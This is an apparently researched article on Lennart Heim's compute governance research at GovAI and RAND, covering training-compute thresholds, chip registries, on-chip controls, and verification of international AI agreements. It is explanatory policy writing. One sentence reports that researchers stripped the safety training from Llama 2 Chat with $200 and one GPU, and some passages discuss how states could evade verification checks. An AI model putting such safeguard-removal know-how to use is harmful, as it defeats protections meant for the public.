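# GovAI's compute governance program under Lennart Heim, 2022 to 2024

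## Heim's route through GovAI to RAND, and how the research was organized

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer who turned to AI policy. From 2022 to early 2024 he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford that advises governments and companies on advanced AI. There he led research on compute governance, the use of oversight or control of computing power to pursue AI policy goals. Heim studied whether governments could monitor AI companies' chips, because they cannot easily see what the companies do with their code and data.

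"Compute" in this field means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, including the chips that supply it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^24. The relevant chips are high-end data-center processors built or sold for AI work. A developer that does not own enough of them can rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon or Google.

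Interest in chips as a point of oversight arose from the rapid growth in the compute used to train AI systems. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the British government, reported that training compute for notable systems had doubled about every six months and had risen 55-millionfold in twelve years. Over roughly the same period, the world's leading supercomputer had become only 245 times faster. Graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, were doubling in computing power per dollar every two and a half years, which comes to less than thirtyfold in twelve years. Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending, as developers bought or rented more specialized chips and ran them for longer.

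Chips are also harder to copy than the datasets and algorithms an AI developer needs, which can be duplicated almost for free. In *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, a 2023 paper that Heim co-signed, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues described computing hardware as centralized, easy to quantify and hard to duplicate. Heim and a larger group of co-authors developed that argument at length in February 2024.

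### From forecasting to a staff post

Heim came to compute governance partly through forecasting. In the RAND interview *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he recalls a calibration workshop where participants estimated quantities such as the number of cows on the planet. He then joined CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform, and met with a group every two weeks to work on predictions. His favorite topics were semiconductors and future demand for compute.

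In 2021 Heim published a series of posts, "Transformative AI and Compute", on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also co-founded Epoch, a research group that collects data on trends in AI. The six-month doubling comes from "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022), which Jaime Sevilla wrote with Heim and four others. Heim cited the figure to governments that summer.

GovAI was in transition when Heim arrived. It had developed within Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and its own documents give both 2016 and 2018 as its starting year. It left the university in 2021. Ben Garfinkel, then acting director, reported that the move had given GovAI more freedom in hiring and fundraising, and that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the years ahead.

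Heim joined GovAI through its Winter Fellowship, a three-month program in Oxford for people new to the field. By June 2022 he was a Research Scholar, a one-year visiting position, and he later became a staff researcher. The *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) uses his career to promote GovAI's training programs. It says he joined "with limited experience" and within two years had become a leading figure whose work had shaped AI policy in the United States and Britain. GovAI was praising a departing colleague, and it did not name any law or rule that his work had influenced.

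Heim was the central researcher in GovAI's compute governance work, and his co-authors changed from paper to paper. Konstantin Pilz worked with him on the data center industry and on the falling cost of reproducing AI capabilities. Janet Egan wrote with him about identity checks for cloud customers and the gap that cloud services leave in export controls, the rules that restrict sending listed technology abroad. Leonie Koessler, a lawyer by training, joined him on training-compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, co-signed much of the policy advice.

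GovAI's compute research relied heavily on Heim. GovAI counted more than 60 research outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. About a dozen were mainly about compute, and Heim was an author of all but one of those, a paper on compute pricing by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager. By May 2024 GovAI had a team of 25, but only two biographies in its staff list mentioned compute. One was Anderljung's, which listed it among several interests. The other was Heim's, and he had already left for RAND.

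GovAI's accounts don't list a separate budget for compute governance. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and $200,000 on travel and venues. Compute governance probably accounted for a small part of the total, since so few people worked on it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, was GovAI's biggest funder to date, and one of its senior program officers, Ajeya Cotra, sat on GovAI's advisory board. In spring 2024 GovAI expected a further Open Philanthropy commitment to cover most of its expenses for two years. It also planned to hire a full-time fundraiser to widen its range of donors.

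### What the early submissions asked for

Heim's first policy papers at GovAI concerned government-funded computing. In 2022 a US task force was designing the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility that would give academics the compute and data that only large companies could afford. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, dated June 30, Heim and Anderljung (2022) argued that academics would also need access to pre-trained models, large systems that a developer has trained at great expense and that others can adapt to many tasks.

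Their case rested on a comparison of costs. Training PaLM, a Google language model, had cost the equivalent of $9 million to $23 million in cloud computing. They estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had needed less than $100 of compute. At most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens (word fragments) each make 400,000 tokens, which cost $24 at OpenAI's price of six cents per thousand. For the price of one training run, a public body could fund a very large number of studies of existing models.

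Heim and Anderljung therefore wanted the facility to host models behind an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers send queries to a model without holding a copy of it. Researchers could spend their compute budgets on those queries, including queries to models hosted by private companies. The host could also watch for misuse and block it. Heim and Anderljung predicted that companies would become less willing over time to let others download their models. They were partly right, as the leading American laboratories mostly kept their best models behind APIs, but Meta and several Chinese companies released theirs for download.

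The June paper also proposed that the facility place stricter requirements on projects that received more compute, an early version of the idea that runs through Heim's later work. A small project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A large one would follow the risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST was then preparing and undergo an extended review, and it might also face external audits or attacks by testers looking for flaws. To set the tiers, Heim and Anderljung suggested starting from a fraction of the FLOP used in the final training run of the most advanced systems. They acknowledged that this number leaves out the rest of the development process and that the right level would differ by field.

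The scheme links compute to risk in two steps. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more good or more harm. Heim and Anderljung defended regulating by compute rather than by intended use because an AI tool for drug discovery could be repurposed to design toxic substances. But a specialized chemistry tool like this might also fall in the lowest compute tier, since, as they noted, leading protein-folding models need much less compute than language models. They did not intend compute to be the only test, and proposed stricter requirements for some high-risk domains, such as health care and biometric identification.

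Britain was meanwhile reviewing its own computing needs. The submission of August 5, 2022 to the Future of Compute Review made five recommendations:

- ask how best to support academic AI research, including whether researchers would do better with money than with compute;
- encourage developers to offer models with serious misuse potential through controlled access;
- enable people outside the AI companies to examine high-compute and influential models;
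- attach more review to larger grants of compute, if Britain created a fund for it;
- work with allies to secure the supply of semiconductors.

On the third point, Heim and Anderljung wrote that a university might not be able to afford even to study a large model. BLOOM, an openly released language model, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable machine had cost more than $199,000 at its release. They also wrote that the compute behind a system could become an important factor in how heavily governments regulate it over the coming decades.

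In 2023 five people from four organizations published a joint reply to the review's final report, calling it "a missed opportunity" in the subtitle. They were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Heim and Anderljung of GovAI; and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the plan for a British research resource but objected that the review gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph, with no practical recommendation.

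Whittlestone and colleagues suggested four ideas. Two of them, tiered access to public compute and academic access to large models, came from the 2022 papers. The other two applied to private companies. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, which could begin as a voluntary pilot, and might later need a license for those runs. Compute providers would run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the few clients who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks check clients to prevent money laundering.

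This was a larger step than the similar wording suggests. Researchers can decline government-provided compute if they dislike the conditions attached to it, but reporting and customer checks would be mandatory for companies that had not sought government support, and enforcing them would require legal powers. The five signatories responded to concerns about the burden by noting that few firms would be affected. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would not apply to most AI research or most commercial computing. This argument holds only while the riskiest models are also the ones that take the most compute to train, a condition Heim later examined with Pilz.

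### When Heim moved to RAND

Heim worked at RAND, a policy research organization with close ties to the US government, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's introduction to the forecasting interview. The interview first came out in December 2024, so RAND must have revised the introduction after he left. GovAI noted his departure, without a date, in its report on 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and said he would remain an Adjunct Fellow. In its May 2024 staff list, GovAI described him as a researcher at RAND and a former Senior Research Fellow at GovAI.

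Other pages differ on Heim's affiliation. The AI, Government, and the Future podcast page *Navigating the Complex Landscape of AI Compute Governance with Lennart Heim* (May 2, 2024) describes him as a GovAI research fellow who "leads GovAI's compute governance work". Lawfare's undated author page, *Lennart Heim*, gives him the same role. An undated speaker page from CPDP, a European data-protection conference, also titled *Lennart Heim*, places him at RAND in Washington.

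Most likely, Heim started at RAND in January 2024, kept a GovAI affiliation while joint papers came out, and was described by others for some months using an outdated biography. The two employers' accounts are consistent and deserve more weight than a podcast's introduction, but they do not show whether he held both jobs for a time. His GovAI staff post ended before the May list, and no more precise date is available.

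### Both sides after the move

At RAND, Heim led research on compute in the Technology and Security Policy Center and, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, was a professor of policy analysis at RAND's graduate school. He focused increasingly on export controls and competition with China. In August 2025, for instance, he joined a podcast episode about American sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China (Schneider 2025, *EMERGENCY POD*).

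Heim remained connected with GovAI after his job there ended. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) highlights six pieces of research, and Heim is a named author of three: the February 2024 report on computing power, a paper on making the activity of AI agents visible, and one on how society can adapt to advanced AI. GovAI's Adjunct Fellow page for him, *Lennart Heim*, also lists later joint work on outside reviews of AI companies' safety frameworks. Of all these works, only the February 2024 report is mainly about compute.

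GovAI's plans also changed. In its review of 2024, it named compute governance as one of three core research areas, alongside risk management at AI companies and the regulation of frontier models. The achievements it cited for compute were the February report and a study of cloud providers, both largely done while Heim was on the staff. For 2025, GovAI's priorities were companies' risk management, frontier regulation, and a new team to assess threats from AI. It also expected to keep supporting work on AI agents, economics and international governance, but it did not list compute as a priority or as an area of continued support.

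GovAI gave no reason for the omission and warned that its plans might change. Some compute governance work could continue under another name, since GovAI already classified its work on training-compute thresholds as frontier regulation. Still, within about a year of the departure of the one staff member it had depended on, compute governance was no longer listed as a separate priority.

Heim left RAND at the end of 2025 and has since worked as an independent researcher in Washington, while remaining a GovAI Adjunct Fellow. His projects include work on China's semiconductor industry and on how society adapts to more capable AI, and he is trying to get AI systems to do some of the policy research. He continues to advise governments and AI companies.

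## The February 2024 argument for governing AI through computing power

On February 14, 2024, Heim and eighteen co-authors published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a general case for governing AI through compute. They argue that compute matters greatly to frontier models, and that governments can track and restrict it more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. From this, they conclude that policies aimed at compute can help governments see who is building advanced AI, influence which projects get resources, and enforce rules. Heim's early submissions had asked for particular policies, but this paper doesn't recommend any.

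Five of the authors, including Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which such rules would directly affect. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect a bias toward AI developers and call that suspicion "healthy". Being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim, and the authors differed widely over which of the policies, if any, would be desirable. The paper is therefore better evidence of what Heim thought possible than of what he wanted governments to do.

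### Why compute matters to frontier models

Training compute had kept growing since Heim reported its growth to the British government in 2022. By 2024, it had increased 350-millionfold in thirteen years.

AI companies pay for this growth because it has reliably improved their models. Scaling laws describe how a model's error on its training task (predicting the next word, for a language model) falls as compute, data and model size increase. The error tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same percentage. Developers cannot tell from a lower error which skills a model will gain, and some skills have appeared suddenly. Some researchers attribute part of this suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

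Compute also matters after training. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that 90% of its workload is inference, the running of trained models. Serving a model to a large public takes thousands of chips, but running a single copy may take only a few dozen. The premise therefore holds better for training and mass deployment than for a small group running a stolen or downloaded copy. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to regulate development as well as use, since regulators could not find every copy once a model had spread.

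### Four properties of compute

Large-scale AI training is detectable because it needs so much equipment and power. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. That is as much as tens of thousands of American households. A site of that size also needs permits and a large grid connection. But finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing, and a determined government might hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

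Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for instance by unplugging it. Governments have much less control over published algorithms. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The supply chain is concentrated, so a government has few firms to deal with. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their very fine circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Competitors cannot catch up quickly, since these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this concentration could change.

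Compute is also quantifiable. Anyone who knows a cluster's hardware and running time can estimate how much training it can do:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilization. A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would need about 32,000 such chips, which would draw about 41 megawatts at the H100's rate.

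The result depends heavily on the inputs. At 30% utilization, for example, the same run needs about 43,000 chips. An inspector who can count chips but not observe their utilization can set only an upper limit on the training done. For 32,000 chips over 90 days, that limit is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount they would perform at full speed.

Sastry and colleagues use a similar calculation to show how few developers a 10^26 limit would affect. They say renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their inputs (an H100 at 30% utilization, rented for $5.60 an hour) give about $520 million. The lower figure fits a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The higher cost strengthens their point, since even fewer organizations could afford it.

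### Twelve ways to use compute

Sastry and colleagues group their twelve illustrative mechanisms under three "capacities". Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, allocation is the ability to change who gets compute and for what, and enforcement is the ability to prevent or punish rule violations. Some of the mechanisms were much closer to ready for use than others.

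| Capacity | Mechanism | State in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimating AI capabilities from public information about compute | In use, but imprecise |
| Visibility | Reports on large training runs from developers and cloud providers | New US requirements for developers; cloud rules in preparation |
| Visibility | International AI chip registry | No settled way to mark chips cheaply and securely |
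| Visibility | Privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads | Billing data available; cryptographic methods in early research |
| Allocation | More compute for beneficial AI | Public and charitable programs under way |
| Allocation | Redistribution across and within countries | Export controls and some public computing in place |
| Allocation | Changing the overall pace of AI progress | Chip subsidies in use; quotas and reserves only ideas |
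| Allocation | Joint international AI project | An idea, with precedents such as the physics laboratory CERN |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | No suitable chips |
| Enforcement | Remote enforcement through hardware | Cryptographic components available; whole system unproven |
| Enforcement | Multiparty control of risky training runs | Speculative |
| Enforcement | Conditions on cloud access | Technically possible for providers; no general legal mandate |

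Under an international chip registry, the manufacturer would give each AI chip a unique identifier at the factory. Manufacturers, sellers, and resellers would report every transfer to a shared ledger, and auditors would check whether the chips were where the ledger listed them. If some were missing, the last registered owner would have to explain why. A state could try to avoid the registry by making unregistered chips, but it would need a secret factory near the state of the art. The registry would show how much compute each owner held, but not what they used it for.

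A compute reserve would give governments some control over the pace of AI progress. One government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price and then resell them or rent out their capacity. Every six months or so, officials would review whether safety measures were keeping up. If they were not, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold the other half for at least six months. The reserve could earn money by using stored chips for graphics or low-risk AI work. Unlike a production quota, the reserve would leave manufacturers with a reason to build new factories.

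The reserve could slow progress but not reverse it, since developers would keep their existing chips and continue improving their algorithms. It would also be expensive, because chip performance per dollar keeps rising and a chip held for six months would lose roughly 13% to 16% of its value relative to a new one. Sastry and colleagues also warn that societies rarely trust officials with power over the pace of a whole technical field.

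Under multiparty control, a developer would describe a planned training run to several key holders, who might include a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Each would assess the risk and, if satisfied, add a cryptographic signature. The chips would begin work only after checking that every signature was present. Nuclear weapons already have a similar safeguard, locks that require more than one authorized person.

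Checking the signatures is the easier part, because multisignature cryptography already exists. The key holders would also need to know that the signed instructions matched the developer's description, which is hard to confirm because a chip processes only very low-level instructions. They would need enough information to judge the run without learning trade secrets, a problem that Sastry and colleagues leave to further research. Each key holder would also have a veto, which could block beneficial projects as well as reckless ones.

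### Where the comparison with uranium fails

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Both are physical inputs to a powerful technology, and both go through a long and expensive process before use. Nuclear inspectors track uranium from the mine through enrichment, and governments might similarly track chips from the factory to the data center. Chips have an advantage in that some production steps have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59.

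But chips do not give off radiation, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. Training also does not use chips up, so the same chip can go on to train another model. In this respect, a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the uranium itself.

The nuclear comparison is weakest once a model has been trained. A country with a nuclear weapon design still needs the material and expertise to build the weapon, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and can copy it almost for free. Control over chips can delay the development of a dangerous model, but it does little once the weights are public. Sastry and colleagues therefore call for strong cybersecurity and for rules that take effect before dangerous weights spread.

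### Risks and the proposed guardrails

Much of private life involves computers, so monitoring compute could expose people's activities. The proposed safeguard is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. High-end data center AI chips were less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in the research, contrasts the data centers the proposals target with the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5, which the proposals would not cover.

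Companies would also have to give regulators information that they hide even from most of their own employees and that spies would want. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators collect as little as possible, use secure channels and limit access. They also hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps through a single yes or no, without learning anything else. Regulators could adopt the ordinary security measures immediately, but the technology needs more research.

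Control over compute could also concentrate power in the hands of officials or of companies that influence them. To reduce this risk, Sastry and colleagues propose legal limits on regulators' demands, judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. They would reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. These safeguards depend on independent courts and a government that obeys court rulings, so they protect people least under the authoritarian regimes that Sastry and colleagues worry about.

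The guardrails are least effective against dangerous models that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than 1/200 of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that anyone could download, with $200 and one GPU. Regular reviews could lower some limits, and a US executive order in October 2023 had already set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Sastry and colleagues accept that most low-compute models must be handled by other policies. They suggest using large, governable clusters to develop defenses before dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper hardware.

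### Criticism from outside

Critics had argued before the paper appeared that compute licenses could shut out competitors, centralize power and let large companies influence their regulators. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard for these objections and respond with the guardrails, which reduce the dangers but don't remove them.

Later criticism focused on controls built into chips. The Tom's Hardware article *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* noted that a criminal who took over a remote off switch could use it against legitimate users. Sastry and colleagues had raised the same danger and argued that only extreme risks might justify such a switch. A May 2024 op-ed, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, opposed the wider idea of modifying chips to serve policy goals.

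The most detailed engineering critique came two years later in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify treaties were the least mature. Ansari blamed a literature written almost entirely by people who do not engage closely with the technology. That is unfair to Heim, a computer engineer whose 2024 paper called technical enforcement "highly speculative". Ansari's more damaging evidence is that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. Governments can calculate with compute more easily than with talent or ideas, but they still need figures they can trust.

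### The premises in 2025 and 2026

AI clusters have grown since the paper appeared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote, puts frontier development in early 2025 near the scale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Even 100,000 H100s would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling, five times as much as the Amazon cluster, and sites that large are harder to hide.

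Inspectors still have trouble telling what happens inside a data center. According to Ansari, software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers. No one has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, and no published study has measured how often inspectors would mistake other computing for AI training if they relied on power readings alone.

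Developers can also spread training over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a developer links several large clusters. In decentralized training, many volunteers or small organizations contribute hardware. Both could make training harder to detect or shut down, and a developer could split its work to keep each part below a reporting limit. If ten sites shared the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP equally, each would need only about 3,200 chips and 4 megawatts.

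Distributed training weakens detectability more than excludability, because the developer still needs the chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant. Decentralized training is a greater challenge if it can use ordinary consumer hardware, which Sastry and colleagues would exempt to protect privacy. In 2024 they considered training on a massive number of scattered gaming chips technically infeasible. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a training protocol as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance relies on. The protocol would let networks of small actors train capable models, but only if they can divide training into tasks that consumer hardware can handle.

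Research on international agreements has tested the argument in more detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) described ten ways to check compliance and gave an example of how a state might evade each. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, named compute as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposed special-purpose monitoring devices in data centers and a jointly verified facility to analyze sensitive information. It presented detailed rules for mobile AI devices as less promising in areas such as weapons, where political obstacles are severe.

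Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

- a state has described its declared AI work accurately;
- that work follows the agreed rules;
- known data centers are not doing undeclared work on a large scale;
- the state has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat on an agreement will choose the task where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the agreement is only about as effective as its weakest check.

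The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Checks with the power sensors would follow the same logic as the chip-count calculation. A developer would first declare its work confidentially, and trusted computers would rerun random parts of it to check for similar results. Inspectors would then estimate how much computing the declared work required and compare it with the power the chips had drawn. A large excess could point to undeclared work. But the comparison requires a good estimate of utilization, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

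They also doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices might avoid some of that expense, since inspectors could attach some of them to existing chips, but both sides would have to trust the devices.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with substantial redundancy, but they expect that a state could get around the technical checks until research advances. States could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews soonest because these need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them will reveal it.

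## Training-compute thresholds and the effect of rising efficiency

Before Heim wrote about regulating by compute, he helped measure how fast training compute was growing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems dating from 1952 to 2022. It plots the logarithm of that compute against publication date and fits straight lines, whose slopes give growth rates. For example, a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year means that compute doubles about every six months.

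Until 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling time then fell to about six months as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. From late 2015, Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large corporate models, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They were less sure of this group because it had fewer than twenty models, which they had picked by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical test.

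An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. Later data fit the slower estimate better. Epoch found that training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, doubling in just over five months. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites that figure in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) but thinks growth has since slowed in pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a large body of data.

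### Who gains when training gets cheaper

While the largest training runs grew, the cost of matching an older model fell. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The computing power of chips per dollar had doubled about every two years. Algorithms had improved faster, halving the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

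Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in what they call compute efficiency, the AI performance that a given sum of money buys:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both functions rise over time, a fixed level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A fixed investment also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues took both effects from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe about more efficient use of data.

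Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that better algorithms then halve the compute needed for that capability every nine months, while the leading developer doubles its physical compute every six months. The leader's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Months later | Compute needed for the capability | Leader's physical compute | Gain in leader's effective compute |
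|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | none |
| 30 | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | about 320-fold |
| 60 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP | about 100,000-fold |

After 30 months the leader has 32 times as much physical compute and uses it ten times as efficiently. A smaller developer with a constant compute budget gains only the factor of ten, so it can train more capable models but has fallen further behind the leader. Cheaper chips would also help the smaller developer. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, this and the tenfold efficiency gain together cut the cost of reaching the same capability about 24-fold in those 30 months, from $100 million to about $4 million.

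These figures depend on the assumed rates. The nine-month halving time comes from image recognition and may differ for other kinds of AI. Because returns diminish, a 320-fold gain in effective compute produces a smaller gain in capability. The leader also cannot keep doubling its compute indefinitely. At an H100's speed and 40% utilization, a 90-day training run of 10^29 FLOP would take about 32 million chips.

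The two effects have different implications for regulators. New dangers will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, so Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of those few companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But if the danger begins at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, that capability remains just as dangerous after the leaders have moved on, and more people can reproduce it each year. In the example, a rule that still applied only above 10^26 FLOP would miss models with that capability well before month 30.

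The leaders can also lose their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra spending barely improved them and others could catch up. A developer that publishes its model's weights removes the delay before others get the same capabilities.

### How long compute governance can last

In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Heim when an individual could train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000, a thousandth of its reported cost. Heim estimated seven or eight years, assuming that algorithmic efficiency would double every year and computing power per dollar every two years.

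Heim thought it would probably take longer, because new algorithms might get harder to find, AI companies had stopped publishing their methods, and the memory on AI chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add little time when costs fall exponentially. If training had to become four times cheaper than expected, he said, that would take only another year or two, and many organizations could spend far more than $100,000. He concluded that governments would have "a five- or 10-year era" in which they could deny people the compute for dangerous models. After that, governments would have to control ordinary computers, centralize the hardware or accept that the models would spread.

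Heim did not really dispute this. He said that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years", and that the leaders could use their better models to defend everyone else against weaker, widely available ones. Later evidence supports Wiblin on the timing. Ord cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year, a rate that would make training such a model a thousand times cheaper in five years.

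Heim's answer therefore depends on whether stronger models can defend against the misuse of weaker ones. They might in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. In biology the attacker may have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one, and for biology they suggest controlling physical inputs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

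Heim and four co-authors developed this side of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024). They note that 29 organizations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. As the number of developers grows, governments will find it harder to control which capabilities exist and who has them, but they can still reduce the harm those capabilities do, much as they adapt to climate change as well as cutting emissions.

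Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures by when they take effect. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognize the emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defense). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files learns less from them (remedy). They offer these measures as illustrations and do not assess how well they would work. The paper therefore explains how to use the time gained through compute governance but does not show that this time will be enough.

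### Compute as a first filter

If compute is a temporary and approximate guide to danger, regulators need to be careful about how they use it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but generally not to decide which safety measures developers must take.

Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly, through a model's error and then its capabilities, and each link is imperfect. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they are expensive, developers can game them, and nobody can run them before the model exists. Training compute, however, can be estimated before a run begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Runs that use more compute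 also cost more, so a high threshold spares small developers.

Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages. A developer that crosses the threshold first notifies the regulator and tests the model for dangerous capabilities. The test results then determine the safety measures. The developer may have to take some precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the weights from theft, but it should be able to drop them if the model proves harmless. Most AI rules would not depend on compute, because even a model trained with little compute can cause harms such as discrimination in hiring.

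Choosing a threshold is difficult. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would apply only to future models, whose abilities are unknown. One below it would leave a margin of safety but burden many developers of harmless models.

The right threshold also changes, but the access effect makes it unclear whether it should rise or fall. Regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improve to keep covering the same capability, which would bring in startups and universities. If they wanted to keep covering only a few companies, they would have to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Heim and Koessler don't resolve this dilemma, though they think regulators will probably be able to raise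 the threshold as they learn which models are safe.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had designed them were a mistake, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure. The laws also left gaps in how to count operations, which developers could exploit.

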